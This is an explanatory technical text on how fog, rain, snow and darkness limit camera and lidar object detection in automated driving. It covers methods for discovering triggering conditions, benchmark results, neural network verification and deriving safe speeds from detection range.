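STPA and ontologies start from what people know about sensors and roads. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) starts from a detector's results and looks for those that the experts' list of triggering conditions does not explain. It uses a Bayesian network, which consists of a diagram of variables, with arrows from causes to effects, and a table of probabilities for each variable. This network is separate from the neural network that detects the objects.

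Experts draw the diagram. In the case study of a lidar detector, two specialists named three direct influences on missed objects: occlusion (something hides part of the object), truncation (part of the object lies outside the field of view) and reflections. In their diagram, weather acts indirectly, by changing the road surface and the illumination, which affect reflections. A diagram for a camera would need a direct arrow from fog to missed objects, because fog lowers contrast even when there are no reflections.

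Each table entry is a proportion counted from the training data. Suppose the data contain 200 objects that are heavily occluded but not truncated, with no reflections, and the detector missed 60 of them. The entry for a miss in these circumstances is 60/200, or 0.30. Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, had already used such tables to map performance around the car. They learned separate tables for each 20 by 10 m cell of its surroundings, because dense fog, for example, can affect distant cells differently from near ones. Their lidar detected objects better close to the car.

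The discovery method then takes objects that were not used in the counting and uses the tables to look up the probability of what happened to each one. Missing an unobstructed car has a probability of 0.02, so it counts as a surprise. An improbable detection also counts as a surprise.

The method judges how surprising 0.02 is by calculating a p-value, the share of training objects with outcomes at least as improbable. Many objects have the same probability, so the p-value is a range from the share with lower probabilities to the share with lower or equal ones. Adee and colleagues set the limit at 5%. Each object counts as a surprise in proportion to how much of its range is below that limit, so a range of 1 to 3% counts as one surprise, 3 to 7% as half a surprise, and 10 to 40% as none.

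The method adds up these values for all objects in a scene and flags the scene if the sum exceeds 5% of the number of objects. A scene with 20 objects needs a sum of more than 1, so the two surprises of 1 and 0.5 would be enough. A scene with ten objects needs a sum of more than 0.5, so a single surprise of 1 is enough. The rule selects scenes for inspection but does not prove that anything unusual caused the misses.

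Experts look at every flagged scene. They either name a condition that is missing from the diagram or classify the scene as an acceptable random occurrence. If they name a condition, they add it to the diagram, re-estimate its tables and repeat the test. Fewer flagged scenes mean the new diagram explains the data better, but the experts still decide whether to accept the condition.

### What the lidar study found

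The data came from four lidars on the roof of a car, mostly on European motorways. Adee and colleagues used 80% of the data for the tables and 20% for the test. On average, the method flagged 3.68% of the test scenes. Its main practical benefit is that it leaves fewer scenes to inspect by hand, since nobody can inspect thousands.

The experts inspected 62 scenes flagged for missed objects and identified ten possible new triggering conditions across 33 of them. Dense traffic and vehicle dimensions were the most common, in 20 scenes each, while cars loaded on a trailer appeared in five. None of the ten was a weather condition. One was an error in the hand-made labels, found in eight scenes, so some of the apparent misses may have been labeling mistakes.

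They added three of the ten conditions to the diagram, tried dense traffic as an influence on occlusion and reflections as well, and also tested what happened without truncation:

| Change to the diagram | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects misses | −24.5% | accepted |
| Traffic density affects occlusion | −49.5% | accepted |
| Traffic density affects reflections | +7.8% | rejected |
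| Motorway or city affects misses | −4.2% | inconclusive |
| Vehicle activity (such as parked or moving) affects misses | +29.0% | rejected |
| Truncation no longer affects misses | +0.45% | inconclusive |

The result for cities was inconclusive because the data held only 863 points from cities, compared with 199,645 from motorways. The diagram could not include other candidates, such as the cars on trailers, because the data had no labels for them. A team that adopts the method can expect to go back and label its recordings for each new candidate the experts propose.

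The calculation is not specific to lidar, so a team could also apply it to a camera network's missed detections. The team would probably find different conditions, and the absence of weather from the lidar results is not evidence that weather is harmless to cameras.

The method can find a condition that no expert had listed, whereas STPA and an ontology are not guaranteed to. It would also flag the missed white car at noon if the miss was surprising enough, but the experts would have nothing to add to the diagram. The experts found no new condition in 29 of the 62 scenes, though Adee and colleagues stress that one may still have been present.

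The method can only flag scenes that the car recorded, so it cannot identify foggy scenes as surprising if the car was never driven in fog. Adee and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. They assume that rare scenes occur in the test data but not in the training data, although in practice the two sets tend to be very similar.

They also acknowledge that arguing for the diagram's completeness remains "a challenging task", even after many rounds. A team could agree to stop once the number of flagged scenes falls below a set level and the experts are satisfied. Even then, a variable missing from the diagram might be responsible for the apparent effect of traffic density on misses. A low number of flagged scenes therefore shows only that the diagram fits the recorded drives. Estimating how much lies outside those drives requires a different kind of statistics.

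### Language models that name risks

Expert inspection is the slowest part of Adee's method, and a multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text, might do some of it. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DriveSOTIF*, fine-tuned such models on driving images paired with questions and answers about perception risks. Such a model can describe thousands of scenes in ordinary words, and a team could use the descriptions as the labels that Adee and colleagues lacked.

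Accuracy on such questions measures how well the model's answers agree with the reference answers. If both mention glare in an image, the answer counts as correct, even if the car's own detector found every vehicle in the image. To get evidence that a named risk is a triggering condition, a team has to compare the detector's recall in images where the risk is present with its recall in similar images where it is absent. This comparison also identifies plausible risks that make no difference to the detector, like the street lamp in the sweeper tests, but it can't reveal a condition that the language model can't describe.

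## What fog, rain, snow and darkness do to images and to detection

A comparison of a detector's recall with and without fog is easy to get wrong. Fog, rain, snow and darkness each alter an image differently, and some alter it in several ways at once. Physics predicts some of these changes, such as how much contrast a grey car loses at a given distance, but only measurement can establish how much accuracy a network then loses.

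### Fog

Fog consists of tiny water droplets that scatter light. They deflect part of the light travelling from the car to the camera, so less of it arrives. They also deflect daylight from all around into the camera, which lays a pale veil over the image. Sakaridis, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data*, used the standard model of these two effects to add artificial fog to clear photographs. For each pixel, it gives

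I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd).

J is the brightness the pixel would have in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, and I is the brightness the camera records. The transmittance t is the share of light from the car that reaches the camera. It falls exponentially with the distance d, and faster in dense fog, which has a larger attenuation coefficient β.

The veil is the same for two points at the same distance, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other, and the difference between them shrinks to the fraction t. The difference between the car and the fog behind it shrinks by the same factor. By convention, visibility V is the distance at which t falls to 5%. Solving exp(−βV) = 0.05 gives V ≈ 3/β. If β is 0.02 per metre, visibility is about 150 m, and a car 75 m away keeps exp(−0.02 × 75), or about 22%, of its contrast. An object at half the visibility always keeps about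 22%, because t at that distance is the square root of 5%.

The table gives the model's results for the grey car in fog with 100 m of visibility. On a scale from 0 to 255, the assumed brightness is 200 for the fog and 60 for the car in clear air. The car is 1.8 m wide, and the camera has 1920 pixels across a field of view of 52°.

| Distance | Contrast left | Car differs from fog by | Width of car in image |
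|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 47% | 66 steps | 142 pixels |
| 50 m | 22% | 31 steps | 71 pixels |
| 100 m | 5% | 7 steps | 35 pixels |
| 120 m | 2.7% | 4 steps | 30 pixels |
| 150 m | 1.1% | 2 steps | 24 pixels |

Between 50 m and 100 m, the car's width in the image halves, but its contrast falls to less than a quarter. At 120 m, the distance required in the STPA example, the car differs from the fog by four brightness steps, and sensor noise can easily be that large. Software could restore the contrast by stretching it by a factor of 36, but this would also magnify the noise and rounding errors, and more training can't do much about that.

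The model assumes that β and A are the same everywhere, but β varies in patchy fog and A varies at night, when headlights illuminate the fog unevenly. The model still explains why rear fog lamps work, because a lit lamp is so much brighter than the fog that it remains visible even when the fog reduces that difference to a few per cent of its original value.

### Rain

Rain affects camera images when it is in the air, on the glass and on the road. A falling drop refracts light from a wide part of the scene, usually including some sky, so it tends to look brighter than whatever is behind it. A drop 2 mm across falls at roughly 6.5 m/s and leaves a streak about 65 mm long during a 10 ms exposure. Each streak hides little of the scene and is gone by the next frame. Drops further away are too small to see individually, but together they lower contrast as thin fog does.

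A drop on the lens or windscreen is a bigger problem because it stays in place. The camera focuses on the road, so a drop close to the lens appears as a large blurred patch. A 3 mm drop 5 cm from the lens spans about 120 pixels in the camera described above, wider than the grey car at 50 m. If the wiper passes once a second, the same drop could distort the car in 30 successive frames.

Water changes how a road reflects light. Dry asphalt scatters light in all directions, but a film of water fills the gaps between the stones and acts as a mirror. The road then shows upside-down images of headlights and brake lights, which a detector can mistake for a second vehicle. Glare can also hide the lane markings.

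Tracking objects over several frames helps with streaks, and a good wiper helps with drops on the glass, but neither helps with reflections. The results of a test in rain therefore depend on the state of the wiper and the light as well as on how hard it is raining.

### Snow

Snowflakes are opaque, so they hide what is behind them, whereas raindrops only distort it. Snowflakes fall at about 1 m/s, but a car at motorway speed drives into them much faster than that. Those close to the camera appear as large pale blotches. Heavy snowfall also lowers the contrast of distant objects.

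Snow on the ground is a separate problem from falling snow and persists in clear weather. It covers lane markings and makes the road, the pavement and the verge look alike. It also changes the background behind other objects. A white car is harder to distinguish from snow than from asphalt, while a pedestrian in a dark coat may be easier. However, the camera's automatic exposure shortens in a bright scene, so dark objects lose detail.

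### Darkness

Photons arrive at random. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the actual number varies from one exposure to the next by about √N. This noise is 1% of the signal at 10,000 photons and 10% at 100. If a pedestrian's coat is 10% darker than the hedge behind it, the difference is ten times the noise at 10,000 photons but only equal to it at 100. A network can in effect average over many pixels, but this works less well for small, distant objects, which cover fewer pixels and also receive less light. A pedestrian at 100 m receives about a quarter of the headlight illumination that reaches one at 50 m.

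The camera can collect more photons by exposing for longer. Quadrupling the exposure halves the relative noise, but anything that moves across the image smears. A camera that takes 30 images a second can expose each for at most 33 milliseconds. If the car is turning at 10° a second, every point in the scene smears over about 11 pixels in that time, while a pedestrian 50 m away is about 20 pixels wide. An exposure of 8 milliseconds reduces the smear to about 3 pixels but collects a quarter of the light.

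Testers can't assume that a system robust to one kind of blur is robust to another. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, point out that motion blur, poor focus and smoothing by the camera's software look similar but have different causes and different spatial patterns.

Oncoming headlights drive the pixels they hit to their maximum value, so those pixels record no detail. Some of the light also scatters in the lens and the windscreen and spreads over neighbouring pixels, where it acts like the veil A(1 − t) in the fog model. This scattered light can hide a pedestrian beside the headlights. Lamps help a detector find the vehicles that carry them, but not a parked car with its lamps off.

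### Four conditions on Swiss roads

Most measurements that cover all four conditions use images from *ACDC*. For this dataset, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) recorded several days of driving in Switzerland, mainly in towns, and selected 4,006 images split almost evenly between fog, night, rain and snow. Each recording has only one of these conditions, and they kept only the stretches where it was intense. They also drove every route again in clear daylight and used GPS to match each adverse image to a clear one from nearly the same spot.

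Annotators first labelled only what they could identify with certainty in the adverse image. They then used the clear image and the video to label areas they could not otherwise make out. Without this second step, the labels would omit the objects that the weather hides, and a network would not be penalized for missing them. Labelling took an average of 3.3 hours per image.

The 2021 results concern segmentation. Sakaridis and colleagues tested networks trained on Cityscapes, an older set of street scenes in good daytime conditions, and then trained the same designs on ACDC. The table gives mIoU in per cent for two of them:

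| Network and training images | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRNet, Cityscapes | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 |
| HRNet, ACDC | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 |
| DeepLabv3+, Cityscapes | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| DeepLabv3+, ACDC | 69.1 | 60.9 | 74.1 | 69.6 |

HRNet trained on Cityscapes scores 80.4% on that dataset but lost about three quarters of that score at night. With the same training, it did worse than DeepLabv3+ in all four conditions, but it did better in all four once both networks had trained on ACDC. A team that compares designs before training them on bad-weather images may pick the wrong one.

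The scores for individual classes fit the physics fairly well. Sakaridis and colleagues trained DeepLabv3+ separately for each condition. Its IoU for pedestrians was lowest in fog, at 53.5%, which they attribute to low contrast and the small size of distant people. It was highest in snow, at 78.2%, possibly because dark clothing stands out against white. IoU for road and pavement was lowest in snow, because snow makes the two look alike. However, the scenes differ between conditions, so some of these differences may not be due to the weather.

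The researchers also tested whether a network's confidence reveals which areas of an image are indiscernible, using a score that rewards low confidence there. At night, DeepLabv3+ scored 59.2% when treated as fully confident about every pixel and 59.1% with its own confidence values. Perfect knowledge of the indiscernible areas would have raised the score to 67.1%.

### Detectors that have never seen bad weather

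Object detectors are closer to the problem of the grey car. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large collection of American driving scenes. They tested the detectors on other clear BDD100K images and, without further training, on ACDC. Three of the detectors belong to the YOLO family, which finds all boxes in a single pass. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then classifies them. DETR uses a transformer, which relates all parts of the image to each other.

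The table shows each detector's mAP in clear weather, with a required overlap of 0.5, and the percentage of that mAP it lost in each condition. The last column is the robustness index, the average mAP over the four conditions divided by the mAP in clear weather.

| Detector | Clear mAP | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n (small) | 60% | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% | 0.73 |
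| YOLOv8m | 67% | 0% | 25% | 23% | 53% | 0.75 |
| YOLO11m | 68% | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% | 0.75 |
| Faster R-CNN | 56% | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% | 0.80 |
| DETR | 28% | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% | 0.69 |

Night is by far the worst condition for every detector, as it was for the segmentation networks. Faster R-CNN has the best index, but the index measures only how much of its own baseline performance a detector retains. YOLO11m had a higher mAP in all four conditions, so the index alone is a poor reason to prefer Faster R-CNN. Faster R-CNN's precision is also a concern. At night it found 69% of the cars, more than YOLO11m's 60%, but only 18% of the boxes it labelled "car" were correct.

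DETR's low index is weak evidence against transformers. Its mAP was 28% in clear weather, so it probably wasn't well trained. All five detectors used the same learning rate and number of training rounds, which may not have suited DETR.

Losses varied a lot between classes. At night, YOLO11m lost 22% of its average precision for cars, 35% for pedestrians, 78% for buses and 91% for trucks, though the truck figure is based on only 22 trucks. The pedestrian results are based on more data and are still poor. YOLO11m detected 55% of pedestrians in clear weather, 47% in snow, 45% in fog, 42% in rain and 36% at night.

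Mahin and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how well a detector's confidence scores match how often it is correct. If a well-calibrated detector gives 100 boxes a score of 0.8, about 80 of them are correct. Calibration error is the average gap between the scores and the share of boxes that are correct, measured over groups of boxes with similar scores. It stayed below 0.03 for the YOLO detectors in every condition, but rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain for Faster R-CNN and from 0.44 to 0.58 at night for DETR.

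A low calibration error indicates only that a detector's confidence scores are reliable for the boxes it outputs. The calculation excludes pedestrians without a box, so YOLO11m could be well calibrated at night while missing nearly two thirds of the pedestrians.

### Why fog looks harmless

Four of the five detectors lost almost no accuracy in fog. This is hard to reconcile with the contrast calculation, and the most likely explanation is that the clear and foggy images differ in much more than fog. The clear images come from American roads and the foggy ones from Swiss roads, with a different camera and different traffic. Based on the object counts that Mahin and colleagues give, the clear test images contain about 11 cars each and the foggy ones about 4. Less crowded scenes are usually easier because fewer cars are hidden behind others. Fog may have reduced the detectors' accuracy considerably,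 with the easier scenes making up for the loss.

Averaging across classes can also hide losses. In fog, YOLO11m's average precision fell by 10% for pedestrians but rose for buses, and mAP counts both classes equally although the foggy images contain 238 pedestrians and only 23 buses. Overall mAP rose slightly, but it falls by about 2% if buses are left out. Mahin and colleagues also record any gain as a drop of zero, so the drops alone don't show that a score rose.

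The same doubt applies to the other conditions. Some of the loss for buses in rain may be due to Swiss buses looking different from American ones. Even within ACDC, the camera was behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow but in front of it at night and in clear weather. Each detector was trained only once, so nobody knows how much the figures would change with a different random start. Mahin and colleagues list 1,661 rainy images from ACDC and don't explain why this differs from the 1,000 its creators count.

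The experiment is still useful, because losses of 50% or more at night, in five detectors of different designs, are too large and consistent to be explained by the choice of images alone. But a difference of a few per cent between two conditions means very little. A better baseline would be clear images from the same routes with the same camera, as in ACDC's matched recordings, although the traffic would still differ between the two drives.

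### Artificial weather

A program that adds fog to a clear photograph leaves the scene, the camera and the labels the same, so any loss of accuracy must come from the change to the image. However, the added fog may not resemble real fog.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested how well segmentation networks' scores on artificially corrupted images predict their scores on real adverse conditions. They took many networks trained on Cityscapes and measured each one's mIoU on ACDC and on Cityscapes images with 15 artificial corruptions of medium severity. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores across networks. A correlation of 1 would mean that a straight line predicts the ACDC scores perfectly from the scores on artificial corruptions, and 0 that it doesn't help at all.

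| Artificial corruption | Real images | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| all 15, averaged | ACDC | 0.759 |
| snow | snow | 0.867 |
| frost | fog | 0.680 |
| fog | fog | 0.349 |
| brightness | night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing networks. This conclusion seems too strong for fog and night. The artificial scores account for 75% of the variation between networks for snow but only 12% for fog, as measured by the squared correlation. Artificial frost, a picture of ice crystals laid over the image, predicted the results in real fog better than artificial fog did. The average may be high partly because some networks are better than others at everything.

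The routines themselves suggest why fog and night do so badly. The fog routine blends a random cloudy pattern into the image without accounting for distance, which matters most in the scattering model, so a car at 10 m fades as much as a car at 100 m. The brightness routine makes images lighter, so it is not a plausible stand-in for night, and it adds no photon noise, motion blur or glare.

The program that Sakaridis and colleagues described in 2018 is more faithful, since it estimates the distance of every pixel and applies the scattering formula. However, they note that its output differs more from real fog as the fog gets denser. A photograph taken in clear weather can contain sharp shadows, a distant blue sky and cars with their lamps off, and the formula does not change these features.

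"Medium severity" also has no fixed meaning across corruption routines. Becker, Weiss and colleagues applied corruptions from several toolkits to the same 5,000 photographs and measured how much each one altered them. The change at level 3 ranged from barely measurable to severe, depending on the routine. Even within a single routine, a higher level didn't always mean a larger change. By two of their three measures, frost altered the images less at level 4 than at level 3. A claim that a detector "withstands level 3 fog" is therefore meaningless without the name of the routine. By contrast, the β in the scattering formula gives a visibility in metres.

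### The same test by day and by night

On a test track, engineers can change one condition and keep everything else the same without using artificial images. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, added "robustness layers" to its crash-avoidance tests in 2026. These layers vary the standard tests, for example by running them in darkness, adding clutter beside the road, or slightly changing the target's angle.

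In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues fitted a saloon car with a production camera, including its perception software, and a production radar. Driving robots repeated the manoeuvres, and satellite positioning measured the target's true position to within 2 cm. They calculated how often each sensor reported the target in roughly the right place for each distance band.

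The camera did much worse at night, reporting the target less often and making larger errors in estimating its distance and speed. It also detected targets at 100 to 150 m less often when they stood at a different angle. The variations hardly affected the radar, which sends out its own millimetre waves and so does not depend on daylight.

This is better evidence about darkness than the drop from BDD100K to ACDC, because the road, the target and the camera were the same by day and by night. But it covers only one camera and dummy targets on one site, and it doesn't include rain or fog. Euro NCAP expects manufacturers to demonstrate performance in those conditions with data from public roads, where testers can't control the fog's density. Perez and colleagues conclude that manufacturers can meet most of the new requirements by adjusting the control software instead of buying better sensors.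 That may be true of the layers they tested other than darkness, but they expect weather to affect perception significantly.

### How far training closes the gap

Training on images taken in bad weather and at night helps greatly. Training on labelled ACDC images closed about 92% of the gap to HRNet's 80.4% score on Cityscapes in rain, 91% in snow, 86% in fog and 75% at night. These percentages are imperfect because they compare scores on different sets of images, but the training clearly helped. It also didn't make HRNet worse in good weather. After training on both datasets together, HRNet scored 81.2% on Cityscapes and 74.8% on ACDC.

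The training set had only 400 images per condition, so most of the performance that the Cityscapes networks lost in 2021 was lost because they had never learned to use information that was still in the image.

Labelling images is slow, so researchers have tried using unlabelled images of bad weather. Sakaridis and colleagues tested eight such methods on an older network that scored 38.0% on ACDC after training on Cityscapes. Six lowered the score, and the best raised it to 45.7%. Labels for just 100 ACDC images, which took about 330 hours to produce, raised it to 47.1%, and labels for all 1,600 training images raised it to 55.3%.

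Newer methods get help from foundation models, which are large networks trained on huge and varied collections of images. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Compatible Knowledge Distillation for Cross-Domain Object Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, built a "teacher" from one called DINOv2. They trained it to detect objects using labelled Cityscapes images and then had it label ACDC images automatically. A much smaller detector trained on both the human and the automatic labels, and only this detector would run in the car. The table gives its mAP on ACDC in per cent, again with a required overlap of 0.5, along with an earlier method from 2022 and the large teacher itself:

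| | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method (2022) | 62.2 | 29.5 | 37.7 | 55.2 |
| Small detector | 66.0 | 35.2 | 42.9 | 55.7 |
| Its teacher | 70.5 | 38.7 | 48.2 | 60.5 |

The gains over the earlier method are modest, at about five points in rain and at night and almost zero in snow. They are also uncertain, because each condition has only about 100 test images. One version of the detector scored 100% for buses in fog, probably because there were so few buses. The small detector scored 9.5 points higher in rain than another recent method that uses DINOv2, but riders and trucks account for about two thirds of that difference.

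These figures can't be compared with those of Mahin and colleagues, because they used four classes and Zhang and colleagues used eight. The fog score again looks suspiciously high. The teacher model scored 70.5% on foggy images from ACDC and 64.9% on clear ones from Cityscapes, although the two averages may not cover exactly the same classes.

Night remains the hardest condition even for the teacher, and using a larger model doesn't seem to solve the problem. A version of DINOv2 with 1.1 billion weights, more than three times as many as this teacher has, reached only 36.4% at night. However, none of these teachers had human labels for night images, and in 2021 such labels more than tripled HRNet's night score. A detector that combined a foundation model with a few hundred labelled night images might do considerably better, unless too little light reaches the camera for any network to find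 the pedestrian.

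## Turning detection limits into limits on driving

Even a detector trained on foggy images misses cars beyond some distance. If engineers can't extend that distance, they can restrict how the vehicle drives so that a late detection does no harm. The word "bound" can refer to such a restriction, but safety papers also use it for a proof about a network and for a statistical limit on its failure rate. Applied to the grey car in fog, the three meanings look like this:

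| Meaning of "bound" | Example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Proof over every input in a defined set | however much haze a program adds to this photograph, up to 30%, the network outputs a box around the car | the network's weights and a mathematical description of the images |
| Statistical upper limit | with 95% confidence, the detector misses at most 1 in 1,000 stationary cars in fog | a large random sample of encounters |
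| Operating restriction | with 100 m of visibility, the vehicle drives no faster than 20 m/s | a known detection range and braking performance |

Hazard analysis can produce an operating restriction. In the STPA example, a speed of 25 m/s required a detection distance of 120 m, and the same reasoning in reverse turns a known detection distance into a top speed. Hazard analysis can't produce a proof, because it doesn't examine the network's weights, or a failure rate, because it doesn't sample encounters, but it can identify which property is worth proving and which rate is worth measuring. Even with the restriction, the vehicle can stop in time only if the detector reports the grey car from far enough away, and someone still has to show that it does.

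### What a proof about a network covers

Formal verification calculates limits that the network's output cannot exceed for any image in a set, which is usually infinite. A test covers only the images used in it. The usual verification method, bound propagation, starts with the range of values that each pixel can have, calculates the resulting range for each unit in the first layer, and continues layer by layer to the output. If the lowest possible score for the grey car's box is 0.6 and the confidence threshold is 0.5, the software will not discard the box for any image in the set.

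The calculated range may be wider than the true one but never narrower. Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1, two units output x, and a third subtracts one of these outputs from the other. The third unit's output is always 0. A program that tracks only ranges gets −1 to 1, because it does not account for both values coming from the same x. Splitting the input range in half and calculating each half separately narrows the result to −0.5 to 0.5. Better methods also track how each unit depends on the input. But every split adds computation, and the excess width tends to grow from layer to layer, so large networks are hard to verify.

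*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. One group of problems requires a proof that an object detector will still detect the same object in at least one box after any small change to the image. The detector is a version of YOLO made for these problems, with a much smaller network in place of its main part and images of 52 by 52 pixels. The camera in the fog example delivers about 770 times as many pixels. The competition also includes an image classifier with 138 million weights, but only in 18 problems, some of which involve changing just a single pixel.

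In a typical verification problem for image networks, every pixel can change independently by a small amount, such as 2 brightness steps. Ladner and colleagues report results for classifiers trained to withstand such changes. One classifier labelled 83.5% of its small test photographs correctly, but the competition's winning tool could prove the label correct and stable for only 66.0%. A wider version labelled 85.4% correctly, but the tool could prove the label for only 60.3% and ran out of time on 14% of the images. Eight of the thirteen verification tools in the competition returned at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, though the winner did so only once.

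### Why real fog escapes the defined set

Fog changes pixels by far more than 2 steps. In the scattering model, fog with 100 m of visibility raises the pixel value of the grey car at 50 m from 60 to about 169. A set in which every pixel may vary by 109 steps contains this foggy image, but it also contains uniform grey images in which the car is invisible. No detector could find the car in every image in the set, so failing this test would not show how well a detector works in fog.

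Researchers therefore describe the change with one or a few numbers for the whole image. A brightness change multiplies every pixel by the same factor. A contrast change moves all pixels towards or away from a middle grey, and simple haze blends the image with a uniform pale colour. A proof then covers every strength of the change up to some maximum. *DeepCert* (2021) used this approach for haze, contrast and blur in images of traffic signs.

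*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives variation in snow as an example of an image change that has no simple formula. One solution is to train a second network to generate the altered images. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, did this for two steering networks, with changes such as brightness and motion blur. Their proofs cover the images the second network can generate, which may not include what a camera would record in the same conditions.

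Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, study conditions closer to real weather. They trained four small networks to steer a simulated car at a constant 8.9 m/s, two for a highway and two for an urban arterial road. For each road, one network learned only from clear images and the other also learned from images with fog, night and low sun. The networks each have between 5,152 and 101,888 units that the verifier must bound. By comparison, a single layer that halves the width and height of a 1920 by 1080 image and applies 16 filters has 8.3 million.

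A simulator can render the same view in clear air and in fog. Ghalan and colleagues considered every blend of the two images, from 0% to 100% of the foggy one, and calculated how far these blends could shift the steering from its value in clear air. They averaged this shift along the route and compared the average with a tolerance derived from the 0.67 m that the car can drift before it leaves its lane. Each calculation took a few minutes on one graphics processor.

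On the highway, the verdicts matched the simulated drives in all six cases with fog, night or low sun, but the researchers had used those drives to set one of the constants in the tolerance, which weakens the evidence. They kept the same constant for the arterial road, where four of six verdicts matched. In the other two cases, fog and night, the network trained on all conditions stayed in its lane, but the verifier could not certify it. The calculation lets the fog's strength vary along the route, and some sequences of strengths push the steering past the tolerance.

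Steering sometimes shifted most at an intermediate fog strength that a test would skip. For the arterial network trained only on clear images, full fog shifted the average steering by 69% of the tolerance, but blending 41% of the foggy image with the clear one shifted it by 101%. Ghalan and colleagues use this to explain why the network left its lane in fog, but the failed drives took place in full fog, where the average shift was within the tolerance. It seems more likely that averaging over the route hid a large error on one stretch.

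A proof about these blends also does not apply to lighter fog, because no uniform fog matches a blend at every distance. If the foggy image has 100 m of visibility, then according to the scattering model, a 41% blend gives an object 10 m away the contrast it would have in real fog with 267 m of visibility, but gives an object 100 m away the contrast it would have with 607 m.

Ghalan and colleagues tried the scattering formula. It reproduced the simulator's fog fairly well, but the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. They left out rain because the simulator draws it with a random element, which two images can't capture. They also couldn't use the matched photographs in ACDC, because the clear and foggy drives differ in viewpoint and traffic as well as weather. Their guarantee therefore extends to a real road only if the simulator's fog affects the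 network as real fog does, which only measurements can establish.

For larger networks, some researchers settle for a statistical guarantee. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) applies this approach to a network that labels street scenes, and classifies each output pixel as robust, non-robust or unknown.

### A safe speed from a detection range

An operating restriction doesn't require access to the weights. Suppose the detector reports a stationary obstacle from a distance D. At speed v, the vehicle covers v·τ during the reaction time τ, and then v²/(2a) while it brakes with deceleration a. It stops in time if

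v·τ + v²/(2a) ≤ D.

Solving this for the highest permitted speed gives

v = a(√(τ² + 2D/a) − τ).

The following numbers are illustrative. Assume that the detector needs 20% of the contrast that the grey car has in clear air. With visibility V = 100 m, the fog model puts the point where 20% remains at D = V·ln 5/ln 20, or about 54 m. If τ is 0.5 s and a is 5 m/s², the vehicle must stay below about 20.8 m/s (75 km/h). On a slippery road, where a is only 3 m/s², the limit is about 16.5 m/s (59 km/h). The same calculation for other visibilities gives:

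| Visibility | Detection range | Top speed, a = 5 m/s² | Top speed, a = 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 27 m | 14.1 m/s | 11.3 m/s |
| 100 m | 54 m | 20.8 m/s | 16.5 m/s |
| 200 m | 107 m | 30.4 m/s | 23.9 m/s |

Halving the visibility lowers the permitted speed by about a third, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The permitted speed also depends heavily on reaction time. The STPA example used a reaction time of 1.4 s, a deceleration of 4 m/s² and a gap of 5 m in front of the grey car. With those values, a detection range of 54 m permits only about 15 m/s.

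Expósito Jiménez, Macher and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality Validation for Automated Driving Systems*, shortened a simulated lidar's view in steps and recorded the collisions. For their top speed of 22.2 m/s, a reaction time of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 4.5 m/s², the formula requires a view of 66 m. The vehicle had no collisions with a view of 60 m or 45 m, but collisions then rose quickly, to about two thirds of cases with 30 m and all cases with 20 m. The formula was cautious here, probably because the vehicle braked harder than 4.5 m/s² or was driving below its top speed.

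A manufacturer can write the result into the ODD as a minimum visibility, or lower the permitted speed as the fog thickens. Either way, the vehicle must detect how dense the fog is while driving.

### Detection range is not a single number

The calculation treats 54 m as a fixed property of the detector, but if the vehicle approached the same grey car many times, the first reliable box would appear at varying distances. Suppose these distances follow a bell curve with a mean of 54 m and a standard deviation of 7 m. A speed limit based on the mean would be too high in half the approaches. To cover 99 approaches out of 100, the team would have to assume a range of 38 m, which permits about 17 m/s with the stronger braking. The team couldn't use the bell curve to find a range that covers all but one approach in a million, because nobody knows whether the curve still fits that far from the mean.

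The contrast a detector needs is not a sharp threshold either. In *A Causal Probabilistic Framework for Perception-Informed Closed-Loop Simulation of Autonomous Driving*, Fei, Johansson and colleagues (2026) assume that detection typically fails when normalized contrast is below 10 and usually succeeds when it is above 30. If these values are percentages of the grey car's contrast in clear air, detection in this fog is uncertain between 40 m and 77 m. The permitted speed would be 17.7 m/s for detection at 40 m and 25.3 m/s for detection at 77 m. Fei and colleagues also require the contrast to be at least 3 times the noise, and preferably 6 times. This requirement may be the harder one to meet at night.

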